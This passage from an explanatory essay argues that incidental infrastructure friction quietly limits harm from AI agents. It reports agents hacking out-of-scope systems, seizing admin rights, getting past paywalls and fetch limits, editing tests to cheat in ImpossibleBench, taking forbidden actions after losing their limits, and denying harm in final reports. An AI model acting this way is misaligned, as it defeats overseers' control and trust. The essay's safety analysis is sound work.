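share of never-solved tasks discussed = 0.93 × D / 198

share of the other tasks discussed = 0.07 × D / 700

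ratio = (0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

D cancels out, so the number of tasks the agents discussed doesn't affect the ratio. The calculation does rely on Bouke's assumption that both percentages describe the same 898 tasks. It is also sensitive to rounding. Anything from 92.5% to 93.5% would appear as 93%, so the ratio could be anywhere from 44 to 51.

The figures also put an upper limit on how many solvable tasks came up. Even if agents discussed all 198 never-solved tasks, D would be about 213, so only about 15 of the other 700 tasks, or 2%, would have appeared on the board.

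The ratio compares tasks, not agents or attempts, so an agent given an impossible task isn't necessarily 47 times as likely to do harm. Tasks that were "never solved" may also turn out to be very hard rather than impossible.

Another possible explanation is that an agent that can't solve its task keeps working, so it has more chances to find the board. OpenAI found that agents took part more often when it let them reason for longer. Bouke reads OpenAI's chart as showing almost no participation at the three lowest of seven reasoning settings and about 7% at the highest.

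Even if time explains the whole ratio, the obstacle still adds risk, because finishing the task is one of the safe ways for a run to end. The earlier agent had an attempt rate of 0.02, a yield of 0.5 and a safe-stop chance of 0.02 at each step. If it also had a 5% chance of finishing its task at each step, its risk over 100 steps would be 12.5%. An obstacle that made the task impossible would raise that risk to 32%, even though the agent would be no more likely to attempt something harmful at any given step.

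### How training can reward workarounds

Training can also make an agent more inclined to look for a way around an obstacle. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the results, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at tasks without a tool it needs. In 950 it fails or reports the problem, and scores zero. In the other 50 it finds a forbidden workaround, produces the expected result and scores one. Training can then reinforce only the workarounds. If the tool had been there, honest solutions would have scored too. The scoring program could also give credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, but only if it can recognise such a report.

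OpenAI found real examples when it reviewed the training of the models behind the July intrusion. One agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with a specified update time, but the site's interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings and found that its browser ran with full administrator rights. It used those rights to take control of the computer and change the time, and training rewarded it for doing so.

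This kind of probing became more frequent over one of the training runs that produced the main model. OpenAI says it was especially common when tools or internet access were missing or faulty. The company attributes some of the unsolvable tasks to unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors, which are hard to eliminate in training at that scale. Unreliable systems may therefore teach a model to work around the kinds of obstacles that could later stop it from doing harm.

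Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) similarly reports that training tasks which a model can cheat on, or can't solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour. In spring 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems including cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It also advises outside testers to confirm that a task is solvable, because agents often try other approaches when a target is offline.

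To test the effect, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments known to allow cheating. In simulated tests, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave as badly. But Anthropic chose the environments because a model could cheat in them, not because something blocked the honest route. The experiment shows that rewarded cheating can lead to more dangerous behaviour, but it doesn't isolate the effect of obstacles.

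### Anthropic's October 2026 report

Anthropic's October 2026 report, which covers the false tip to the Philadelphia police, describes unintended actions Claude took in evaluations and internal use. Two of the report's four categories involve getting around a restriction. In one, Claude reached data behind an access token or a fee. In the other, it used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own tool for opening web pages.

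These cases show that a blocked agent doesn't always stop, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Anthropic was reporting unintended actions, so it would not have included a run in which Claude met a paywall and gave up. The company also considers these cases much less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents.

Many of the restrictions were presumably deliberate, since a website's fee is meant to keep out people who haven't paid. An agent that looks for a way around deliberate restrictions has even less reason to treat a busy server or a locked file as a signal to stop. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the review.

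### When the obstacle blocks the way out

The fourth premise is that obstacles leave an agent's safe options alone. This did not hold in the January 2026 test described earlier, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up and the abort command failed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) lists this run as one of four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. A working command would have ended the run, but it would have prevented the break-in only if the model had tried to stop beforehand. Anthropic missed the incident in its first search of about 141,000 transcripts and found it in August, while collecting transcripts for METR.

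The faulty command isn't incidental friction as defined earlier, because it blocked a safe action. But a single fault can block both harmful and safe actions. For example, an overloaded mail server could stop an agent from sending out confidential files and from asking its supervisor for help.

Bouke separates the chance that an agent tries to stop from the chance that it actually does. If q is the chance at each step that the agent tries to stop, and c is the share of those attempts that work, then

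g = q × c

where g is the safe-stop chance. For the early Claude Opus 4.6, q was above zero but c was zero. Someone who looked only at how the run ended would conclude that the model never tried to stop.

The table uses the same agent as before. It has an attempt rate of 0.02 and a yield of 0.5 without friction, and it cannot finish its task. It tries to stop on one step in 50.

| What the obstacle blocks | Risk over 100 steps | Risk with no step limit |
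|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.7% | 33.3% |
| Nine in ten harmful attempts that would otherwise succeed | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Nine in ten of those, and nine in ten attempts to stop | 8.7% | 33.3% |
| Nine in ten attempts to stop | 58.4% | 83.3% |

If an obstacle blocks harmful actions as often as it blocks the agent's attempts to stop, it delays the outcome without changing it. The delay still helps if the run has a step limit or someone is watching. But only one of the 22 incident reports Bouke examined, the one about the failed command, records whether the agent had a way to stop.

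### ImpossibleBench and the option to ask for help

Giving an agent a working way out of an impossible task can make a large difference. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took programming tasks with automatic tests and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. In one version with 349 tasks, the tests required two incompatible results from the same program. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions and to stop if the tests were flawed. Any model that passed had therefore cheated, for example by editing the tests or by writing a program that recognised them.

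GPT-5 cheated on 54% of these tasks and o3, another OpenAI model, on 49%. Although the models had permission to stop, the harness kept each run going for a fixed number of turns and reported every failed submission to the model. The researchers then gave the models a phrase they could submit to call for a human and end the run immediately. Cheating fell to 9% for GPT-5 and 12% for o3, with only a small loss of performance on ordinary tasks. Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated on about half of the tasks, improved much less.

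It isn't clear how much of the drop came from the exit itself, because the researchers also had to tell the models when to use it, and wording alone can have a large effect. On a different set of tasks, a stricter prompt without the exit cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. Bouke adds that the study didn't count calls for a human as a separate outcome, so the exit may have led the models to stop more often or changed what they tried in the first place.

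In the same study, repeated failure made models somewhat more likely to cheat. The average cheating rate rose from 33% to 38% when models were allowed several submissions, with an error report after each failure. Models also cheated more often on impossible versions of originally easy tasks than on those of harder ones, which suggests that difficulty alone doesn't explain why agents look for workarounds.

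Zhong and colleagues also tried making the test files read-only. This worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, and the read-only setting blocked only one of them. Hiding the tests entirely cut successful cheating to almost nothing, but the models then did worse on ordinary tasks.

All these models date from 2025, so the exact percentages may not carry over to current agents. Cheating on a programming test also does far less damage than deleting another team's data.

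### Unclear limits and open opportunities

An obstacle may push an agent off its planned route, but the risk of harm also depends on whether the agent knows its limits and whether a forbidden route is open. Ying and colleagues varied these factors separately and found, as described earlier, that agents took forbidden actions mainly when they were no longer aware of their limits and the action was available.

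A second experiment tested five models on ten further kinds of office and technical work, including refunds and database maintenance. The models were under pressure to finish, could no longer see their limits and were able to carry out the forbidden action. They took that action in 62% of 250 runs. With the limits restored and everything else unchanged, they never took it in another 250 runs.

Agents lost their limits through compaction, which shortens the conversation. In four of the ten kinds of work, agents took the forbidden action in 87% of runs when the shortened conversation left out their limits, and in none when it kept them. Tighter deadlines and similar pressures had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 49% to 61% among agents in the first experiment that had lost their limits and had a forbidden route open.

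In all of these runs, the agent could still complete its task by a permitted route. The experiments don't show what an agent does when it knows its limits and can't finish without crossing them, so they don't establish that clear limits are enough to make obstacles harmless.

OpenAI's July tests come closer to that situation. Bouke quotes the independent investigators' conclusion that the agents "knew hacking Hugging Face was out of scope". About 700 agents took part anyway. Instructions may still have helped. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI used the same cybersecurity test to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its task. The rate fell by more than 99% when OpenAI added the instructions and harness from its commercial coding product.

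Test results may also exaggerate how badly agents react to obstacles in ordinary use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how OpenAI models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six models did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for models that most often misjudged what the test was measuring. Telling a model the test's correct purpose and telling it an incorrect one shifted its results in opposite directions.

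### When friction lowers total risk and when it raises it

An obstacle lowers total risk if it prevents more harm than it provokes. Suppose it stops an action that would have done an amount of harm H. With a chance w, the agent responds by trying a harmful workaround, which succeeds with a chance v and does an amount of harm W. The obstacle is worth having if

w × v × W < H

If the agent tries a workaround after one block in 20, half of the workarounds succeed, and each successful one does as much harm (H) as the original action would have, the workarounds cause an average harm of 0.05 × 0.5 × H, or 0.025H, per block. The obstacle still prevents 97.5% of the harm.

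The balance changes when the obstacle also blocks legitimate work. An overloaded server rejects harmless commands as readily as harmful ones, and any rejection may prompt a workaround. If the server blocks L legitimate actions for every harmful one, and the agent reacts in the same way to both, the condition becomes

(L + 1) × w × v × W < H

An agent with an attempt rate of 0.02 takes 49 other actions for each harmful attempt. If all 49 are legitimate and go through the same server, L is 49. The table uses invented numbers to show how much this matters, and assumes that half of all workarounds succeed.

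| Obstacle | Blocks that lead to a workaround | Harm of a workaround | Harm provoked for each H prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock on files the agent has no reason to touch | 1 in 20 | H | 0.025H |
| The same lock | 1 in 20 | 100H | 2.5H |
| Overloaded server | 1 in 100 | H | 0.25H |
| Overloaded server | 1 in 20 | H | 1.25H |

In the second and fourth rows, the obstacle does more harm than good. More frequent overloads wouldn't change whether the server provokes more harm than it prevents, because both would increase in the same proportion.

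Nobody has measured how often ordinary friction leads to a harmful workaround, and the rate probably varies with the obstacle. For example, when an automatic retry gets a command through after a brief overload, the failure is never reported to the model, so the overload doesn't prompt a workaround or prevent harm.

Friction is most likely to lower total risk when it protects something the agent doesn't need and the agent can still finish its task or stop. An open file in atlas-old on the shared server would be an example, provided the agent's own temporary files remain easy to delete. Friction is most likely to raise the risk when it blocks the task itself and the agent has no working way to give up, but has a credential or connection that leads to something more valuable.

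## How better infrastructure removes the protection unnoticed

Suppose the company replaces its shared server. The old server ran Windows and was slow, and somebody usually had the files in atlas-old open. The new one runs Linux, which lets a user delete a file that another program is reading, and it can delete a large folder in seconds. The engineers who chose it compared price, speed and downtime. After the move, staff stop complaining about "file in use" errors, and the engineers count that as a success. If the agent now tries to delete atlas-old by mistake, the deletion will succeed.

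This is silent removal, the loss of incidental friction through a change that nobody reviewed as a safety change.

### The argument and the objections to it

The case for worrying about such changes goes as follows:

1. Incidental friction lowers the yield, the chance that an out-of-scope attempt takes effect.
2. Nobody records that it does.
3. Companies judge changes to their infrastructure on speed, cost and reliability.
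4. When the friction goes, the agent's attempt rate doesn't fall in step.
5. Harm therefore rises, and no safety review comes first.

Friction doesn't always lower the yield by much. An agent that waits for a lock to clear or finds another route may still succeed, and an obstacle that blocks the agent's own task can lead it to do something worse. Removing such friction sacrifices little protection and may even improve safety. The argument applies to friction that persists however often the agent tries, such as a file that somebody keeps open all day, and to delays long enough for a person to step in.

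The old server may have logged an error for every deletion it refused, but such an error doesn't show that the deletion was out of scope or that nothing else would have stopped it. An engineer who reads the log sees a nuisance to fix. Bouke's audit found that even researchers who test agents for safety seldom separate blocked attempts from successful ones; an ordinary IT department has less reason to do so.

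The claim about how companies judge changes is too sweeping, because many companies check a new server for security before anyone uses it. A careful reviewer might notice that the agent's account can delete other teams' folders and revoke that permission, in which case the open files would no longer matter. But security reviewers normally look for weaknesses in the new system and have no reason to ask whether the old system's faults were useful. The objection is therefore strongest for companies whose agents already have narrow permissions, and these companies depended least on friction.

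The attempt rate is the most uncertain part. The Boundary-Bench trials suggested that agents try more forbidden things when they can't finish a task, so an upgrade that unblocks an agent's legitimate work could lower its attempt rate a good deal. However, it would have to eliminate nine attempts in ten to cancel out a tenfold rise in yield. Some attempts also have nothing to do with the obstacle. An agent that mistakes atlas-old for rubbish doesn't know that the files are open until its first deletion fails, so closing the files can't make that first attempt less likely.

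Speed can also have the opposite effect. The attempt rate is the chance of an out-of-scope attempt at each step, and an agent that spends less time waiting takes more steps per hour. If a faster server doubles the number of steps per hour, the agent makes twice as many out-of-scope attempts per hour at the same attempt rate.

No public account of an agent deleting data, including those of PocketOS and the 48,218 files, attributes the loss to an upgrade that removed a lock or a delay. The argument is based instead on how the parts work, which readers can at least confirm in software documentation.

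### PostgreSQL's option to disconnect everyone first

In PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, the DROP DATABASE command deletes a database and the files that hold its data. According to the manual page *DROP DATABASE*, only the database's owner can run the command, and nobody can undo it. The command fails if anyone else is connected to the database, unless the user adds the FORCE option.

In a hypothetical case, a company keeps its customers' orders in a database called "shop", and its website stays connected to it day and night. The company asks an agent to delete leftover test databases, using an account that owns every database on the server. The agent wrongly decides that "shop" is one of the leftovers. A plain DROP DATABASE command fails because the website is connected. The company keeps those connections open to sell things, and nobody there has thought of them as protection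 for the data. With the FORCE option, PostgreSQL disconnects the website and deletes the orders.

The option arrived in version 13, on September 24, 2020. The release notes, PostgreSQL (2020), mention it in two short sentences among well over a hundred other changes. FORCE isn't on their separate list of incompatibilities for administrators to check before upgrading, because every existing command still works as before. Compatibility checks look for things that used to work and will now fail, so a fully compatible upgrade can still silently remove a protection by allowing something that used to fail.

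The developers added the option for convenience. In *proposal* (Stehule and Haas, 2015), a thread on their mailing list, Stehule explained that GoodData already used its own version. The company had about 2,000 databases on each server and created and dropped many of them every day. In *dropdb --force* (December 2018), Rembiałkowski proposed adding the option to PostgreSQL's tool for deleting databases. He gave one argument in favour, that many administrators seemed to want it, and one against, that it was "another possible foot-gun for the unwary".

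So the developers knew about the danger, and they gave the change a real review. Lane (2019), in *Re: dropdb --force*, judged a later draft to be far from ready, partly because it lacked a required permission check. The finished version has one. Kapila (2019), in *pgsql*, the message announcing the change, explains that users can force a deletion only if they have the right to end other people's sessions. This counts against the idea that engineers look only at speed, cost and reliability. But PostgreSQL's developers had to judge the option for all their users at once, and they couldn't know that in one company the refusal was the only thing stopping an agent from deleting the order database.

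Upgrading to version 13 removes no protection by itself, since the plain command still fails while other sessions are connected. Even before version 13, an administrator or a persistent agent with the right permissions could end those sessions with a separate command and then delete the database. The FORCE option combined these two steps into one, which matters most for an agent that would have stopped to check again after the first failure.

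The protection is more likely to disappear later, when someone at the company starts using the option. Automated tests often leave connections open, which makes the nightly clean-up of test databases fail. An engineer adds FORCE to the company's shared clean-up tool, the failures stop, and a colleague approves the change as a reliability fix. The agent uses the same tool, so it can now delete a database that is in use without choosing to force the deletion, and it won't see an error that might have made it reconsider.

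Hagander, a member of PostgreSQL's core team, introduced the feature in a slide presentation, using an example database named "production", the usual name for a live system. The ordinary command hangs, and the next line repeats it with FORCE. The name may have been a joke, but he presents the refusal as an annoyance to get past.

PostgreSQL still won't force the deletion of a database that has prepared transactions, which are changes held ready for a final go-ahead, or one that takes part in certain kinds of live copying to or from another server. The force option has also met some resistance. In *pg_dump needs an option to add the force flag to the drop*, a user asked for it in the tools that back up and restore databases. A developer doubted that this made sense, since anyone still using the database would then see it half restored. The objection was about confusing users, not losing data,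 but it could still keep forced deletion out of those tools.

### Five improvements and the evidence about them

Automatic retries remove brief obstacles. If a busy server rejects half of all requests at random, a library that tries each request up to three times gets seven in eight through. Amazon's documentation establishes how retries behave, but it is an inference that they have ever carried a harmful action past an overload. Such a case would be hard to find because a successful retry leaves the agent with no error to report.

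Raising a request limit weakens the cap without removing it. On the server that accepted 1,000 deletions an hour, a script needed just over 48 hours to delete 48,218 files. If the owner raises the limit to 10,000 because backups keep hitting it, the same script finishes in less than five hours. If it started at six in the evening, it would finish before eleven that night, whereas under the old limit it would be only about a third of the way through when staff arrived the next morning. This too is inference, and the only public account in which a usage limit may have saved anything is the interrupted email clean-up, which is weak evidence.

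The evidence is better for automatic scaling, because the overload at OpenAI did expose the agents that had taken over the package server. But the effect of scaling is still a guess, since nobody has reported that OpenAI scaled the server automatically.

When several agents work on one software project, each commonly gets a separate workspace with its own copy of the files. The agents then no longer overwrite each other's edits or wait for each other's locks, but this also removes collisions that might have led a developer to check what they were doing. Separate copies have a direct safety benefit because a mistake in one leaves the others intact, as long as the separation is complete. In the case of the 48,218 files, the separation was incomplete because the agent's "mirror" of the project contained links back to the original. That loss shows the danger of incomplete separation, but not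 that locks would have helped. For most companies, the benefit of separate copies probably outweighs the loss of friction.

Interfaces built for agents let a model call a service directly instead of clicking through web pages. A web page made for people may load slowly, show 20 items at a time and ask "Are you sure?" before it deletes anything. A direct interface can drop all three. The deletion at PocketOS shows the harm a missing confirmation can do, but it isn't a clean example of lost incidental friction, because confirmation pages are usually added deliberately to prevent slips. That slow pages and short lists have protected anyone is an inference, drawn mostly from what happened to Summer Yue's inbox. An interface for agents can also make them safer by offering fewer commands or by explaining its refusals, and such explanations helped in the LEANGUARD study.

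### Blown fuses on the Therac-20

The Therac-25 accidents show how a protection can disappear before anyone learns how much safety depended on it. The machine, made by the Canadian company AECL, was computer-controlled and treated cancer with radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, could produce either X-rays or a beam of electrons. In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake and changed the entry to "e". She had done this many times and was fast. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and by then part of the software had stopped checking for changes, so one part of the machine used the corrected entry and another used the old one.

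The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the one prescribed. The machine often paused for trivial reasons, so the operator pressed the key to proceed. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times as much, in less than a second. The patient died five months later. Three weeks after the accident, the same thing happened to another patient at the hospital, who also died.

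AECL had taken some of the software from an older model, the Therac-20. After the second accident, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, wondered whether his Therac-20 had the same bug. Students trained on this machine, and whenever a new class started, it blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers. This could happen three times a week and then not again for months. Borger worked out that new students made many different typing mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Certain sequences of corrections triggered the same bug, which blew the fuses.

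Nobody in Chicago received an overdose, because the Therac-20 had independent electrical circuits that kept the beam from turning on. The Therac-25 relied largely on software instead. In the terms used for agents, certain quick corrections by a user triggered dangerous attempts on both machines, but none succeeded on the Therac-20.

The circuits were safeguards rather than incidental friction, since engineers had installed them to prevent exactly this kind of harm, but how much depended on them stayed hidden. Each blown fuse was evidence that the circuits had just stopped the software from doing something unsafe, but for years it was only a nuisance to the people who used the machine. AECL must have known that the Therac-25 lacked the circuits. It could have learned from the blown fuses how often the circuits were needed, but Borger didn't explain the fuses until patients had died.

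After an earlier overdose, AECL modified the machines, and in September 1985 it claimed an improvement in safety of "at least five orders of magnitude" (a factor of 100,000). When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported a patient with unexplained burns, the company replied that neither the machine nor its operator could have caused them. The hospital's physicist later wrote that claims like these were why the staff hadn't suspected an overdose.

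The typing that the Therac-25 saved its operators comes closer to incidental friction. Operators didn't have to re-enter the whole prescription after a mistake, and a later change let them confirm values by pressing the return key. Leveson and Turner conclude that these choices made the machine easier to use "at the expense of safety". Retyping everything would have slowed the operators down, and the bug appeared only when they edited quickly. Anyone at AECL who thought about the extra typing probably saw it as wasted time.

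They also warn against assuming that software is safe because people have used it for years. They argue that safety is a property of the whole system, not of the software alone. An agent with a clean record on the old Windows server is like the Therac-20's software. Its record covers the agent and the server together, so it doesn't show that the agent will be safe on the new Linux machine.

Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where hardware backups still exist, software often controls them. A single software fault could then both cause the dangerous action and disable the backup.

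### Why nothing breaks when the protection goes

Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, describes hidden dependence on how a system happens to behave. It concerns the interfaces through which programs use one another's functions. Once an interface has enough users, according to Google's book on software engineering, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", regardless of what the developers promise in the documentation.

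The book's example is a set of five words, such as "apple" and "durian", stored in a hash table, which makes items quick to find but doesn't guarantee their order. In practice the order often stays the same, so programmers write code that works only if "durian" comes first. When somebody introduces a faster kind of hash table, the order changes and their programs fail. Some programming languages now shuffle the order on purpose so that nobody relies on it, but some programmers began relying on the shuffled order as a source of random numbers.

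A company's safety can depend on a lock just as the code depends on the durian, but a broken program fails quickly and its owner complains. When a company loses a protective lock, all its programs keep working, some of them better than before. The loss becomes visible only when an agent next attempts something harmful. If such attempts occur at random and average one a year, there is about a 60% chance that none will occur in the first six months after the upgrade. By then the engineers will have closed the project, and six months without an incident will look like evidence that the new server is safe.

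Leveson's later work on accidents calls the wider pattern asynchronous evolution, in which one part of a system changes without the necessary changes to another, though each part may be sound in itself. The first Ariane 5 rocket, lost in 1996, used the Ariane 4's guidance software but flew a different trajectory. In the shared server example, the engineers replaced the machine but left the agent with the wide permissions it had received when open files were blocking many of its deletions.

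A change of model can also cause the mismatch. The company may keep the same server but move to a newer model that closes the program holding a file before deleting the file. Because the server hasn't changed, the infrastructure team would have nothing to review.

Leveson also stresses that a safety margin can gradually shrink without anyone deciding to reduce it, as people respond to ordinary pressure to work faster and spend less. A company might buy faster disks in March, turn on retries in May and raise a request limit in September. Each change is sensible and removes only part of what protected atlas-old, so a reviewer of any one change could truthfully report that other obstacles remained.

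### When nobody built the fence

The usual advice against careless removal comes from Chesterton's *The Thing* (1929). A reformer sees no use for a fence across a road and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer tells him he may destroy it only once he can explain what it is for.

The rule would have been useful at AECL. Engineers had put the Therac-20's protective circuits there for a reason, so anyone who asked what they were for could have found an answer. Leveson and Turner similarly urge designers to record the reasons for their decisions, so that nobody undoes those decisions by accident. The rule would also protect the forgotten delay on deletions described earlier, if the engineer who added it had left a note.

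Engineers can apply Chesterton's test, which is to find out why something exists before removing it, and still remove incidental friction without noticing the protection it gave. Suppose an engineer wants to remove a file lock and learns that it exists to keep two people from overwriting each other's edits. The new system merges edits automatically, so removing the lock passes the test. But the lock also happened to block deletions, which even a complete account of its purpose would leave out.

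A slow disk is harder still, because nobody decided that deletions should take eight minutes, so there is no purpose to look up. Asking what a feature is for works when somebody built it to prevent the harm in question. With friction, the engineer would have to ask what the feature has been preventing, and would have no obvious place to start.

### Privacy that depended on the cost of spying

This problem arose with police surveillance in *United States v. Jones*, where officers attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed it for four weeks. In a separate opinion, Supreme Court Justice Alito (2012) observed that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Four weeks of constant watching would have taken a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, which the police could justify only in an unusually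 important investigation. GPS made the same surveillance cheap, although no legislature had voted to allow more of it.

All nine justices agreed that the officers had carried out a search under the Constitution, but disagreed about why. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Jones* explains that the majority relied on the physical attachment of the device to the car. Alito, whom three other justices joined, thought this missed the point, since the government could track people without touching their cars. He would have drawn the line at long-term monitoring in most investigations, because people had always assumed that the police couldn't do it. He left open whether that line applied to extraordinary crimes, where the police might have paid for such surveillance even with the old methods. In effect, he proposed a legal limit that roughly matched the practical one that had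 disappeared. He also thought legislators were better placed than judges to write it.

The legal scholar Harry Surden had given a general account of such losses five years earlier, in *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007). He distinguishes explicit constraints, such as a fence built to keep people out, from latent ones, which are difficulties that arise from the state of technology. A latent constraint used to protect court files. They often contained social security numbers and bank details, and anyone could read them, but a reader had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the files and search through thousands of pages. This effort kept most people's details private until courts put searchable files online.

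Surden argues that policymakers overlook latent constraints because they pay little attention to what prevents a behavior as long as something does. The lack of a privacy law for court files therefore didn't mean that anyone had decided to leave the details in them unprotected. Similarly, a company may have no rule against its agent deleting other teams' folders because its managers never needed one.

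Surden adds that this kind of protection tends to fail abruptly. A law only deters people from an action, but a practical barrier can rule it out while the barrier lasts. When a new technology removes the barrier, the action can go straight from nearly impossible to easy.

The comparison with AI agents is imperfect. The cost of a surveillance team kept most police forces from trying, while an open file stops an agent only after it has tried. Police officers also have budgets and superiors, and a delay that would make a person give up may not deter an agent. But cheaper infrastructure could also increase the number of attempts if it leads a company to run fifty agents instead of five.

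Surden's most useful idea for engineers is a way to look for threatened protections before they disappear. He starts with what a new technology makes easier and then asks what the earlier difficulty had prevented. His main example is the radio tag, a small chip on a product that a scanner can read through a wall or a bag. The tag makes it easier to find out what is inside a closed container, so anyone who relied on a closed briefcase for privacy is at risk, even if no one has complained yet.

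PostgreSQL's FORCE option reduces the work of disconnecting other users. That work had been preventing some deletions, including those of any database that someone was using. The new file server reduces waiting time and "file in use" errors, which suggests that the old one had been preventing long deletions and deletions of open files. An engineer can start from what each change makes easier, without knowing who built what, or why.

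Surden also points out that latent constraints are imprecise. The difficulty of searching paper records hindered honest researchers as well as identity thieves, and a lock blocks legitimate clean-ups as well as mistaken ones. A company that discovers what an old obstacle was preventing can prohibit that action directly instead of restoring the obstacle. For example, it can keep the faster server and forbid the agent to delete other teams' folders.

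## Using near misses to find hidden protections

A near miss is an event that caused no serious harm but would have under slightly different conditions. If an agent tries to delete another team's archive and fails because a colleague has it open, the error in the log may be the only sign that having the archive open protected it. A company that understands the error learns about the protection before losing it. But people tend to misread near misses, and most would see only a failed deletion.

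### Why a lucky escape looks like a success

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager. Depending on the version they read, the manager's decisions led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss in which the mission escaped failure only by chance. Participants rated the manager similarly after a success and a near miss, and both sets of ratings differed significantly from those given after a failure.

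A second set of studies tested whether near misses also change what people do. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed participants data on past failures and gave one group an extra paragraph about near misses. People with near-miss information were more inclined to choose the riskier option. They felt safer, although they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

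It isn't always a mistake to feel safer after an escape, because a barrier that holds is some evidence that it is strong. But a blocked attempt is also evidence that the agent makes such attempts. Suppose a team thinks that a lock lets through either 5% or 50% of attempts, and that the agent attempts a harmful deletion in either 1% or 10% of its runs. It considers each possibility equally likely. In the next run the agent tries, and the lock holds. The team can update both estimates with Bayes' rule:

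| | Before | After one blocked attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a run includes an attempt | 5.5% | 9.2% |
| Chance that an attempt gets through | 27.5% | 20.5% |
| Chance of a harmful deletion per run | 1.5% | 1.9% |

The team should trust the lock more and the agent less, and with these invented numbers the overall risk goes up. If the team had already known how often the agent tries, the first row would stay the same and the other two would fall, so the team would be right to feel a little safer.

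The same researchers later found that people's response to a near miss depends largely on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people see as disasters that did not occur, from "vulnerable" ones, which they see as disasters that almost happened. People take more risks after the first kind, as if the system had coped with the danger, and more precautions after the second. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes studies in which both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after near misses with floods or hurricanes.

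An entry in an agent's log reads like a resilient near miss by default. "Deletion failed: file in use" suggests that the system coped. "The agent tried to delete the sales archive, and failed only because a report was open" describes the same event as a vulnerable near miss. The near-miss experiments were about space missions and storms, so they don't show how strongly engineers misread logs. But OpenAI's on-call staff advised letting the test run continue after the June 27 alert, and people treated the Therac-20's blown fuses as a nuisance for years.

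### How nuclear regulators score an event that harmed nobody

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission doesn't leave the reading of a near miss to intuition. Its Accident Sequence Precursor program calculates how close an event at a power plant came to damaging the reactor core. In simplified form, the analysts do four things:

1. They take the event as given, so anything that failed counts as failed.
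2. They list the barriers that still stood between the event and damage to the core.
3. They give each of those barriers its usual chance of failing, even if it worked on the day.
4. They calculate the chance that the remaining barriers would all have failed.

If the barriers fail independently, the last step is a multiplication:

chance of damage, given the event = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is one barrier's chance of failing. Real barriers can share a weakness, such as a common power supply, so the analysts use a detailed model of the plant. An event with a result of at least one in a million is a precursor, and one with at least one in 1,000 is a significant precursor.

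The third step corrects the error that Dillon and Tinsley found. A pump that started when the operators needed it might have failed to start, and the calculation includes that possibility instead of treating the pump's success as certain.

One significant precursor came to light in 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid in one place. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held in the cooling water. The lining withstood the reactor's pressure, although engineers had added it to resist corrosion and had not counted on it to hold pressure.

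### Why agents can't report near misses the way pilots do

Aviation collects reports of near misses from the people involved. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator. The reports are confidential, and NASA doesn't license or punish pilots. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), the accident investigation annex to the international civil aviation treaty requires countries to investigate near misses without assigning blame.

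This works because a pilot who nearly hits another aircraft usually knows it. On the shared server, the agent's operator may never learn that a deletion failed, and the owners of the folder certainly won't. The agent can detect that its command failed, but its account is less reliable than a pilot's. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes a system called ROGUE-AI that reruns reported agent incidents. Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of the 136 sessions in which it did harm, and GPT-5.6-luna's did so in 18 of 49 such sessions.

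Those sessions ended in actual harm, and agents might describe failed attempts more accurately. Still, a company that wants to find its near misses has to check its logs and the state of its systems as well as its agents' reports.

### Five steps for reviewing failed actions

The nuclear method can be adapted to an agent's log as follows:

1. Collect the actions that failed, and check what actually changed.
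2. Keep those that would have caused harm if they had worked.
3. Record why each one failed.
4. Ask whether the same obstacle would stop the action on a retry, and whether it would do so after any planned upgrade.
5. Estimate the harm without the friction.

The invented log below lists one week of failed actions by an agent that tidies the old Windows server and handles some office work. The company is about to move the files to a faster Linux server and raise the request limit from 1,000 an hour to 10,000.

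| | Action | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delete the agent's own temporary file | File in use |
| 2 | Delete the sales archive, a single large file that belongs to another team | File in use |
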